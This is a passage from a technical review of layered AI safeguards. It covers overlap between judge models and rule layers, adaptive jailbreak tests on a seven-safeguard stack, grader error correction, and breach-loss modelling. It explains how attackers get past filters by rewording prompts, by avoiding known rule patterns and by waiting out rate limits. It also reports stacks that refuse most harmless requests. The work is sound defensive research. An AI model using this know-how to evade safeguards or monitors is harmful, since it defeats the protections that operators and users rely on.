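This bound equals 1 only when all the miss rates are equal, and rises as they move apart. In the running example, n is 2 under the product rule, 1.40 with a correlation of 0.3, and 1.13 at the maximum correlation. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. When the blocklist was paired with a judge, the lower bound on n was at least 1.83, so even complete overlap would have looked almost like independence. Reports of n therefore need to include the bound.

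With referrals counted as misses, the results were:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On this measure, four judges together are worth less than one judge with the rule layer. The figure for all five layers is very uncertain because only two actions got past all of them. The difference between the two kinds of pair reappeared when Yang reran the Claude judges with fixed model versions, although some individual miss rates changed a great deal.

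### What a new layer adds

A layer's own miss rate is a poor predictor of how many additional attacks it will stop. Yang added a layer to each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that the new layer caught and the stack had missed. With referrals counted as misses, a fourth judge caught 22 more harmful actions across the four stacks, while the rule layer caught 86 more. Their miss rates were almost the same, 13.3% for the average judge and 13.9% for the rule layer.

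Yang then added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The improved layer still added 86 catches, because the judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules found. The crude blocklist, which stopped only one in seven harmful actions, added nine catches.

Developers still need to consider each layer's accuracy, because the number of equivalent layers measures only overlap. A pair can score close to 2 even if one of its layers is nearly useless. On one of the datasets, the rule layer missed more than half of the harmful actions, and pairing it with a judge was no longer clearly better than using two judges. A new layer has to be good at catching attacks that the existing layers miss, and a developer can measure this by testing the layer on those attacks.

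Even a strongly correlated layer can be worth having. The second judge halved the miss rate, from 10.5% to 5.2%, although the product rule predicted a tenfold reduction. In the example with the hard tenth, a second layer lowers the expected loss per attempt from $18,500 to about $11,900. Littlewood and colleagues likewise found clear evidence that using diverse versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Unlike the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's study, which vote, any safeguard layer can block an attack on its own, so adding one can't raise the joint miss rate unless it changes what the other layers receive.

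Each extra layer also causes more false refusals and costs money to run. A layer that catches nothing the others miss has these drawbacks but prevents no additional breaches.

### Why the judges overlap

Yang estimated how much of the overlap between judges came from actions that are hard for any layer. For each pair of judges, Yang rated an action's difficulty by the share of the other layers that missed it, then calculated how much of the excess over the product rule this rating explained. With only the other two judges as raters, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how Yang counted referrals. Adding the rule layer as a rater lowered this to 32% or 48%.

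The answer changes because the rule layer's misses carry little information about which actions judges find hard. The unexplained part can't count as evidence of a flaw the judges share, because a better measure of difficulty might explain it too. Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, tended to fool two judges at once. They did so less often than undisguised ones, but there were very few such cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed also couldn't separate the two explanations, difficulty and a shared flaw, in their experiment with seven safeguards.

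### Counting a referral to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, while each of the other layers referred between 2 and 17. Yang had no human reviewers in the test, so somebody had to decide whether a referral was a catch or a miss. Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions:

| Result | Referral counted as a catch | Referral counted as a miss |
|---|---|---|
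| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of GPT-5.5 with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons on one dataset in which the rule layer and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Catches GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these only became larger or smaller, so "reversed" is too strong a word for them. But GPT-5.5's miss rate changed sevenfold, enough to move it from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. In every case, counting a referral as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better.

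A breach model can treat the human reviewer as one more layer. If reviewers wrongly approved a fifth of the harmful actions that GPT-5.5 referred to them, its effective miss rate would be 1.4% + 0.2 × 8.4% = 3.1%. The reviewers' error rate would need its own test, because they see the actions a judge was unsure about, which people may also find hard to assess.

### Without an adaptive attacker

Yang's own project produced the rule layer and all three datasets, and the developers added rules when actions in the largest dataset exposed gaps. As a check, Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them, and in pairs that included the rule layer, the failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-perfect match with the product rule may therefore not hold for other kinds of action.

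The study's main limitation is that it tested no attacks adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them. The rule layer would then miss every such action, and the joint miss rate for the rule layer and a judge would rise from 1.3% to at least the judge's own 10.5%, assuming these actions were no easier for the judge to catch. The rate could go higher because the attacker also controls the text the judge reads. Yang warns deployers not to take a score near 2 as protection against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss.

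## Testing the assembled stack

A fixed test set may contain few or none of the attacks that an adaptive attacker would find. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a stack "has no measured robustness" if its developers have tested the layers only one at a time. Other researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines stage by stage.

Assembling a stack can also introduce faults that testing each layer alone would not reveal. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) combined four safeguards for an AI agent's memory. At first, one of them lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. This fault caused a crash, but Bhowmik warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifiers are.

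Testing only part of a system can also make it look weaker than it is. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that earlier studies reported high jailbreak success rates but tested the model without the filters that usually surround it. When they added input and output filters, nearly every technique they tried was detectable by at least one filter.

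### Three quantities

A harmful behaviour, such as writing working malware, is different from a prompt, which is the exact text an attacker sends to get it. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this distinction to separate three quantities:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which an attacker can reach the same behaviours past each layer separately, with prompts tailored to that layer.
- Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which the layers miss the same prompt. Yang measured this for agent actions, and the correlation formula for the joint miss rate requires it.
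- The assembled-stack residual is the breach rate when the attacker works against the whole system.

None of these determines another. Suppose a stack has a filter that blocks improbable text and a classifier that looks for harmful meaning. For each of ten behaviours, an attacker finds a fluent prompt that passes the filter and a garbled prompt that passes the classifier, so the attacker can get all ten behaviours past either layer alone. But the classifier catches every fluent prompt and the filter catches every garbled one, so the layers never miss the same prompt. The breach rate of the pair could still be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the behaviours the attacker can elicit with prompts that are both fluent and harmless-looking.

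Nor does a test on the original prompt show how a layer would handle one that an earlier layer has reworded.

### Seven safeguards tested separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards, using 100 harmful behaviours from the public test set JailbreakBench. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the same year that refuses much more readily.

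The layers act in this order:

1. A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing text that the model itself finds improbable.
2. An anomaly statistic looks for unusual text without using a model.
3. A probe reads the model's activations at a middle layer of its network.
4. A second probe reads an early layer.
5. A guard model, a separate classifier with eight billion parameters, checks the prompt and the reply.
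6. A priming prompt adds instructions that make the model more inclined to refuse.
7. An aggregator makes four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, gets a reply to each and returns one from the majority, whether that is refusing or complying.

The researchers set the thresholds of the first four layers so that each would block about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. They then attacked each safeguard with an automated search that took that safeguard into account. The search typically tried 720 candidate prompts for each behaviour, starting from prompts it had already found when attacking the unprotected model. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds, so each attack success rate below comes from 300 campaigns.

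The third column of the table comes from a separate test in which every layer received the same 800 prompts. It shows how many prompts would have given the user exactly the unprotected model's reply. The last column covers 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Attack success | Model's own reply returned (of 800) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
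| None | 74% | 800 | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 800 | 8% |
| Anomaly statistic | 74% | 793 | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 770 | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 800 | 15% |
| Guard model | 3% | 14 | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 3 | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 0 | 20% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the attack success rate, and the aggregator reduced it a little. The priming prompt did not protect against this attack, and it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that increase refusals of all requests from those that help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The priming prompt appears to be the first kind.

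### The no-safeguard control

Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the results of the separate attacks to find out whether pairs of safeguards were vulnerable on the same behaviours. The correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. On their own, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But two runs of the same attack also tend to succeed on the same behaviours when no safeguard is present, because some behaviours are easier to get from the model than others. The pairwise correlations between the three runs on the unprotected model were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. A correlation between two safeguards is evidence that they have something in common only if it exceeds this level.

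None of the 15 pairs had a correlation detectably above 0.620. Five estimates exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% confidence interval was 0.343 wide. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard model stopped nearly every attack, so its results varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated how much of the correlation came from the difficulty of the behaviours. They measured each behaviour's difficulty by the success rate against the unprotected model and adjusted for it. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. The estimate from a statistical model of the same data was 83%.

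A correlation of 0.6 is far from zero, so these results don't show that the layers fail independently. The test also had little chance of finding a shared flaw in this stack. In six of the 15 pairs, both safeguards left nearly all the model's replies unchanged, so comparing them was almost the same as comparing two attacks on the unprotected model.

### The same prompts through every layer

The 800 shared prompts were the final results of eight searches, one against the unprotected model and one against each safeguard. Four of the seven layers returned the model's own reply to nearly all of these prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model's results. Without that control, the two would look like the worst possible case of layers failing together.

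Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts in any such test. In this experiment, that comparison accounted for nearly all the correlations between layers. Only the priming prompt, the aggregator and the guard model changed enough replies for a pairing to add information, and the effect was small.

The attacks also transferred easily between layers. With the guard model excluded, a prompt breached the layer it was written for 71.7% of the time and other layers 69.5% of the time. This small difference doesn't show that the attack was unusually general, because most of the layers had done nothing that an attacker would need to adapt to. The shared-prompt results come from a single run, so they are less certain than the others.

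### Breach rates for whole stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the full stack, the same stack without the guard model, and four pairs of layers. For each combination, they also calculated a composed estimate from the single-layer tests, counting a behaviour as breached only if the separate attacks on every layer in the combination had breached it.

| Stack | Measured | Composed from single-layer tests | Best layer alone |
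|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The full stack had 7 breaches in 300 campaigns, against a composed estimate of 5. These numbers are too small for a useful comparison. For each of the other five stacks, the composed estimate of the breach rate was 7 to 10 percentage points too low, and all five differences were statistically significant.

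Adding a second layer gave no measurable protection, since no pair had a lower breach rate than its better layer alone. Combining all six layers lowered the breach rate from 65% for the best single layer to 57%, but the composed estimate had predicted a drop more than twice as large.

### Why the composed estimate was too low

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but their own control suggests that most of it comes from chance in the search, which breaches a slightly different set of behaviours each time. Each run against the unprotected model breaches about 74% of behaviours. With a correlation of 0.620 between runs, two runs both breach about 67%. If a developer treated these runs as tests of two layers, the composed estimate for a system with no safeguards would be 67%, 7 points below the true rate. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points.

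The likelihood filter and the anomaly statistic each changed the outcome for at most 7 of the 800 shared prompts, so they could hardly have interacted. Their composed estimate was still 7 points too low.

With six layers, chance can lower the estimate in more places. If the behaviours' difficulties follow the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used for repeated attempts, six runs against the unprotected model would all succeed on only 56% of behaviours. That is 18 points below the true rate, so chance could easily explain the 10-point gap for the six-layer stack.

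Multiplying the six success rates gives a far worse estimate, 14%, because each single-layer test includes the model's own refusals and the product therefore counts them six times. A better method counts them once, by starting from the 74% success rate against the unprotected model and multiplying by the fraction of breaches that remains when each layer is added on its own. That fraction is 72/74 for the likelihood filter, 73/74 for the middle-layer probe, 65/74 for the aggregator, and 1 for the layers that gave no reduction. This gives 62% for six layers and 2.5% for all seven, compared with measured rates of 57% and 2.3%. For each pair, the method gives the better layer's own rate, which is within 3 points of the measured one. This is a weak test of the product rule because most of these layers had almost no effect.

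Interactions between layers can still change a breach rate in either direction. The order of the layers doesn't affect the breach rate if each one reads the original prompt and can only block it. But the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model receives. To get past both, an attacker needs a prompt that still works when the model is instructed to refuse and the prompt's characters are randomly changed. This may be why six layers did better than the aggregator alone.

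On Llama-2, the aggregator may have helped the attacker. The search had found 100 prompts against the aggregator, and the researchers tried them with and without it. The prompts succeeded 53 times with the aggregator and 42 times without it. The aggregator could help an attacker because its majority vote chooses a harmful reply whenever most of the altered copies get one, even if the model would have refused the original prompt. But a difference of this size could also be chance.

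### False refusals in the assembled stack

The evidence for interaction is much stronger for false refusals. Each safeguard alone refused between 8% and 39% of the 100 harmless requests. Sixty requests were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, so the composed estimate is 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, which included all 60 of those requests and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

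The most likely cause of this gap is the combination of the priming prompt and the aggregator. A model that answers a harmless request both when it is told to be cautious and when the request is garbled may refuse when the two are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the probes also react to the altered text, but they describe the probes as reading the original prompt before either layer acts. The guard model doesn't explain the gap, since the stack without it refused 82% against a composed estimate of 56%. Luck in the search can't explain it either, because these tests involved no search and all three runs gave identical results.

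The single-layer refusals overlapped, since independent refusals would have given 81% instead of 60%. The interaction cancelled out the advantage of this overlap, which a developer choosing layers based on these tests might expect to limit false refusals.

Against this attack, a deployer would do better with the guard model alone than with all seven layers. With only the guard model, the system had a 3% breach rate and refused 26% of the harmless requests. Adding the other six layers raised those refusals to 83% and lowered the breach rate to 2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

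These refusal rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the requests resemble harmful ones. On another set of 400 harmless requests chosen to test excessive caution, the full stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a composed estimate of 90%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system, which uses a probe and a classifier, flagged 0.05% of real queries during a month-long trial.

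The extra processing that safeguards require can also simply add up. In Bhowmik's test on harmless conversations, one memory safeguard increased the number of tokens the agent processed by 1.5%, another by 3.0%, and the full set of four by 4.5%. No combination detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Two of the four safeguards never blocked anything, so they had little opportunity to interact with the rest.

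### A model that refuses more

On Llama-2, the attack succeeded against the unprotected model in only 14.7% of campaigns, and many of the comparisons were uninformative. The three control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, a spread too wide to judge any pair of safeguards by. Difficulty explained 34% of the average correlation, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

The full stack had no breaches in 300 campaigns, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests, so its security had no practical value. The unprotected model already refused half of the requests in the first set and 88% in the second.

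Without the guard model, the stack's breach rate was 6.3%, compared with a composed estimate of 1.3%. The priming prompt alone had a rate of 5.3%. Luck in the search could again explain the low estimate, because the Beta calculation gives about 1% for six runs against unprotected Llama-2.

The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts (64%) on this model, but the breach results were almost the same as with no safeguard, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A breach model that used that rate as a measure of protection would count the language model's own refusals twice.

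### Limits of whole-system tests

Both target models are old, and current models are much harder to jailbreak. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because a test of shared failures is informative only if the safeguards sometimes fail. Luo and Han (2026) had the same problem when they tested combinations of 15 safeguards in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs on leading commercial models, so Luo and Han used weaker models for most of their experiments.

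The result also depends on the attacker. A second automated search got past Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model in 19% of campaigns, compared with 3% for the first, so the full stack's 2% breach rate might not hold against the second search. In an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, participants in a paid red-teaming programme found no universal jailbreak that gave detailed answers to all the target questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

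Changing a stack can make an earlier test out of date. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider the same seven layers a different system if their order changes. Clymer and colleagues expect a company to update its safeguards every 24 hours, so a test that takes weeks would describe a version that is no longer in use.

Testing every possible stack isn't practical. Seven layers can form 127 stacks, even in a fixed order. Luo and Han used about 2,200 GPU hours to test only some combinations. Human red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing Cunningham and colleagues' production system, with rewards of up to $35,000.

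Even a test of that size may find too few breaches to compare systems. The researchers define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red team found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the researchers' previous system. The new system's rate per attempt is nearly four times lower, but if the two were equally strong, a difference at least this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. These rates also aren't the probability that an attempt causes a breach, because they exclude attacks that answered five questions or fewer.

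The number of campaigns needed quickly becomes impractical as breaches get rarer. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a breach rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, a tester would need to run about 23,500 independent campaigns against each system.

### What composed models can still do

Alotaibi and Ahmed still recommend single-layer tests, which need few resources and show whether a layer has any effect, but they advise against combining the results to estimate the stack's breach rate. This seems too strict for a first selection. Single-layer tests would have shown a developer that the guard model provided nearly all the protection, and the product rule, with the model's own refusals counted once, gave a reasonable approximation of the breach rate.

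Luo and Han's results allow a similar check. They measured how much of the original attack success remained with each stage alone and with eight combinations of stages. Multiplying the single-stage results for each attack and averaging the products gives an estimate that is too low for six of the eight combinations, but always by less than a factor of two. For the combination they recommend for high-security systems, the estimate is 2.4% and the measured figure is 2.6%. Their attacks were not adapted to the safeguards, so the product rule probably looks better here than it would against a determined attacker.

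One of their results shows that whole-system measurements need checking too. Two input filters together stopped every prompt from one type of attack, but when output filters were added, 3% of the behaviours were breached. Adding filters that can only block replies can't cause breaches, so something else probably differed between the tests.

Running the same prompts through each candidate layer can also help in choosing layers before a full attack. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak conversations. A probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They then built their production system around this combination and had people attack the whole system.

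A developer who has a breach rate for the whole stack still needs a model to estimate losses from it. The rate can replace the joint miss rate in a simulation if it is applied to the right unit. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2.3% is the probability of a breach per campaign, in which the attacker searches through hundreds of candidate prompts, so applying the repeated-attempts formula to each prompt would greatly overstate the risk. With the running example's average loss of $185,000 per breach, the expected loss is about $4,300 per campaign. The 95% interval for the breach rate, 1% to 4%, gives a range of about $1,900 to $7,400, which reflects only sampling error in tests against one type of attacker.

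## Estimating the attack-success inputs

Most probabilities in a breach model start as the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in that fraction, but not for grading errors, any differences between the test attacks and those the deployed system will face, or any changes to the system since the test.

### Small samples

Redaction stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data in Moulton and colleagues' test, which Laplace's rule turns into a success probability of 1.9%. A cautious deployer also wants to know how high the true probability could be. If it is p, all 50 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

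p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 5.8%. At any higher p, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. With a mean loss of $185,000 per leak, the expected loss is about $3,560 at 1.9% and $10,760 at 5.8%.

The same reasoning gives an interval for any number of successes. The exact binomial interval, which Yang uses, excludes any p for which the chance of a count as low as the observed one, or the chance of one as high, is below 2.5%. For 0 successes in 50 attempts, this two-sided interval extends to 7.1%, so testers should state whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided. The Wilson interval, which Alotaibi and Ahmed use, is an approximation that also works for small counts. The usual textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small counts. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the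 interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A simulation needs a whole distribution for the attack's success rate, which Bayes' theorem supplies. If Beta(a, b) describes the tester's beliefs about that rate before the test, Beta(a + k, b + n − k) describes them after k successes in n attempts. Laplace's rule starts from Beta(1, 1), so 0 successes in 50 attempts give Beta(1, 51), with a mean of 1/52 and a 95th percentile of 5.7%. Another standard starting distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a mean of 1.0% from the same results. Changing only the starting distribution in this way cuts the expected loss to about $1,800.

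Suppose the miss rates in the running example, 10% and 5%, came from 100 attacks on each classifier. If the program starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior for each rate, draws both rates from the resulting distributions and multiplies them, 95% of the results lie between about 0.2% and 1.4%. The expected loss per attempt could then range from about $360 to $2,600, even if the layers fail independently.

Entering the upper bound for every layer would exaggerate the risk. If two layers each stopped 50 of 50 attacks, multiplying the 95th percentiles of their attack-success rates gives 0.33%. Drawing both rates at random and multiplying them gives a 95th percentile of about 0.15%, because both rates are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at once.

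All these formulas assume independent trials. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 300 campaigns against each system, but these covered only 100 behaviours, with three runs on each. With a correlation of 0.62 between the three runs, the campaigns give about as much information about other behaviours as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.62), or 134, independent ones. The published interval for the unprotected Vicuna model, 69% to 79%, would therefore widen to about 67% to 81%.

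The researchers found no breaches of the full stack in 300 campaigns on Llama-2. They report this as no successful attack found within the search budget, which is more accurate than reporting a breach rate of zero. The one-sided upper bound on the breach rate is 1% if the campaigns were independent and 3% if the repeated runs added no information.

### Errors by the grader

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model grade the responses against a rubric. In 6,474 cases they sent it the same input twice with its randomness setting at zero, and in 4.7% of them it changed its verdict on whether there had been a breach. They therefore graded each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random disagreement but cannot correct a systematic mistake. When the five votes split, the majority agreed with a human annotator only 56% of the time, no better than chance for these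 responses.

The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader, from another developer, judged 167 of those 240 to be breaches. If the researchers had counted refusals as safe, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the guard model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduces this problem by using an uncensored model as the grader. It also counts partial successes as breaches, so a breach model that uses its success rates must include partial successes in its loss distribution.

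One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample deliberately favoured hard cases. The grader's votes were split on 341 responses, it had refused to grade 197, and its votes were unanimous on the other 80. The grader's precision, the share of its reported breaches that the annotator confirmed, was 0.85 (342 of 402). Its recall, the share of the annotator's breaches that it found, was 0.69 (342 of 494). It missed more breaches than it wrongly reported. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the human labels where they existed raised attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard, though another annotator might have set a different threshold for a breach.

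### Correcting for those errors

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the count. Let θ be the true breach rate, r the recall, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that the grader calls breaches. The measured rate p includes both real breaches and false ones:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language-model graders. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

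In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured such error rates for four graders on 596 responses, 45% of which human labellers had already judged harmful by majority vote. One grader was a classifier trained to recognise harmful responses, and the other three were small chat models with a short grading instruction. The last three columns are derived from Gao's published figures.

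| Grader | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success reported | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim of either 53% or 3%. Larger models would probably do better than these three, and Gao did not tune the grading instruction.

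Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision, but notes that this removes only false positives. The method also becomes inaccurate when the breach rate changes, because precision depends on how common breaches are. Suppose a new safeguard reduces the true breach rate to 3% and the HarmBench classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The measured rate would be 18%. Multiplying it by the classifier's previous precision of 0.835 gives 15%, while the full correction gives 3%.

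The full correction fails if the grader is weak. For Qwen2.5-3B, r − f is only 0.053, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the estimate by 19 points. In simulations by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a different estimator called PPI++ held up better:

θ = h + λ(g_all − g_labelled)

Here h is the breach rate in a human-labelled sample, and the g terms are the breach rates based on the grader's labels, for all the responses and for that sample. A weak grader gets a small weight λ, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

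Rare breaches are also hard to measure. A grader alone cannot measure a breach rate of 0.5% if its false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 1%. Since there will be few reported breaches, people can check all of them, and also check a random sample of the remaining responses for missed breaches.

The grader's error rates must also be measured on responses like those in the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's hard sample, the annotator found 124 responses harmless, but the grader labelled 60 of them as breaches, a false positive rate of 48%. Correcting with that sample's error rates would turn the 74% success rate against the unprotected model into 123%, and the guard model's 3% into −218%. The grader was far more accurate over the whole experiment than on the cases it found hardest.

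A grader's error rates also differ between the models whose answers it grades. In one of Fiedler's tests, a grader marked biology answers from two models, and r − f was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models can rank the weaker one higher with high apparent confidence, as happened in Fiedler's data.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found similar shifts in jailbreak tests when the attack, the target model or the topic changed. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed with the grader on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) It reports that the graders it tested were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. That overstates how poorly they would do on a whole test, because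 the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

Some safeguards could affect the grader as well as the model. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful text, the three chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. With a chat model as the grader, a safeguard that only made the assistant apologise before complying would therefore seem to reduce breaches. A grader similar to the stack's output classifier will probably miss a larger share of breaches than it would of harmful responses in general, because it grades only responses that the classifier has already passed as harmless.

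### The mix of attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a fixed string of machine-optimised text, and none of the 100 fluent prompts from their automated search. The threshold was the same both times. As with direct and indirect injections, the input to the simulation is therefore an average, weighted by the share w of attacks that use each method:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

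The table applies equal weights to the filter's results.

| Attack | Success with no safeguard | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent prompts from the search | 74% | 72% |
| Fixed string added to the request | 32% | 0% |
| Harmful request as written | 7% | 7% |
| Equal mix of the three | 38% | 26% |

With equal weights, the filter seems to prevent 30% of breaches. But attackers who notice that the fixed string no longer works have a reason to switch to fluent prompts. If all of them do, the filter prevents about 3% of breaches, and that reduction could be due to chance.

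The guard model's breach rate also depended on the search method. It was 3% under Alotaibi and Ahmed's first search and 19% under their second, which used a language model to rewrite the request in response to each reply. The second search tried about 24 prompts per behaviour, a thirtieth as many as the first, and breached the other six safeguards much less often. Compared with the unprotected model, the guard model prevented 96% of breaches by the first search but only 13% by the second. The 95% intervals for the two breach rates, 1.6% to 5.6% and 15.0% to 23.8%, do not overlap, so a tester with only the first result could not have anticipated the second.

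A modeller who expects nine attackers in ten to use the first method would enter a success rate of 4.6%, for an expected loss of $8,600 per campaign. An even split gives 11% and $20,700. Both estimates are too low for an attacker who tries one method and then the other. At least one of the two methods succeeded in 64 of 300 cases, or 21%, which is higher than any weighted average of 3% and 19% and raises the expected loss to $39,500. A simulation can represent this by using the weights only to choose which method the attacker tries first, then letting the attacker switch to the other after a block.

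Real weights are hard to obtain. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, say that traffic from model providers would be the best evidence but that privacy restrictions rule it out. They instead used archived pages from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak prompts. For each day in 2023 with available data, they sampled prompts in proportion to their net votes and added relabelled prompts from another public collection. Votes show which prompts people recommended, not how often anyone used them, and attackers may keep their best prompts private. The dataset also covers only single-turn jailbreaks written by people, so a model with these weights would omit both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacks.

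### Rewording the same attack

Rewording a known attack may be enough to get it past a safeguard. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter that looks for eight text patterns typical of jailbreaks. In a first test with 17 probes, the filter removed every jailbreak finding and every leak of the system prompt. It did far worse on a larger set of attack templates, and worse still after Gemini 2.5 Flash had rewritten each template in five ways.

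| Attack | Originals blocked | 95% interval | Rewordings blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8% to 42% | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2% to 11% |
| System-prompt leak | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7% to 59% | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0% to 9% |

The choice of test set affects a breach model more than rewording does here. Rewording raises the filter's miss rate on jailbreaks from 80% to 95%, which increases the breach probability by about a fifth. But a modeller who relied on the first test would have entered a miss rate near zero.

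The evidence for the drop is modest. Five rewordings of one template are not independent, so the published p-value of 0.04 for jailbreaks is probably too low. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings to see whether they kept their harmful intent. A determined attacker could also do more damage than one model following one instruction.

Maiorano concludes that budget controls, such as rate limits and caps on reply length, still work when attacks are reworded. The test gives little support for this, because the controls didn't block any of the original attacks either when requests were sent slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. In an earlier run at full speed, the systems with these controls blocked 98% to 100% of attacks. A simulation that used the full-speed figure would overestimate the protection from the rate limit, because attackers can avoid it by waiting between requests.

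### A different setting

Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful agent actions across three datasets, with an exact 95% interval of about 11% to 16.5%. The miss rate on each dataset fell outside that interval. It was 6.2% and 6.1% on two of them and 52.9% (46 of 87) on the third, a held-out set of cloud, database and similar actions that the default rules do not target.

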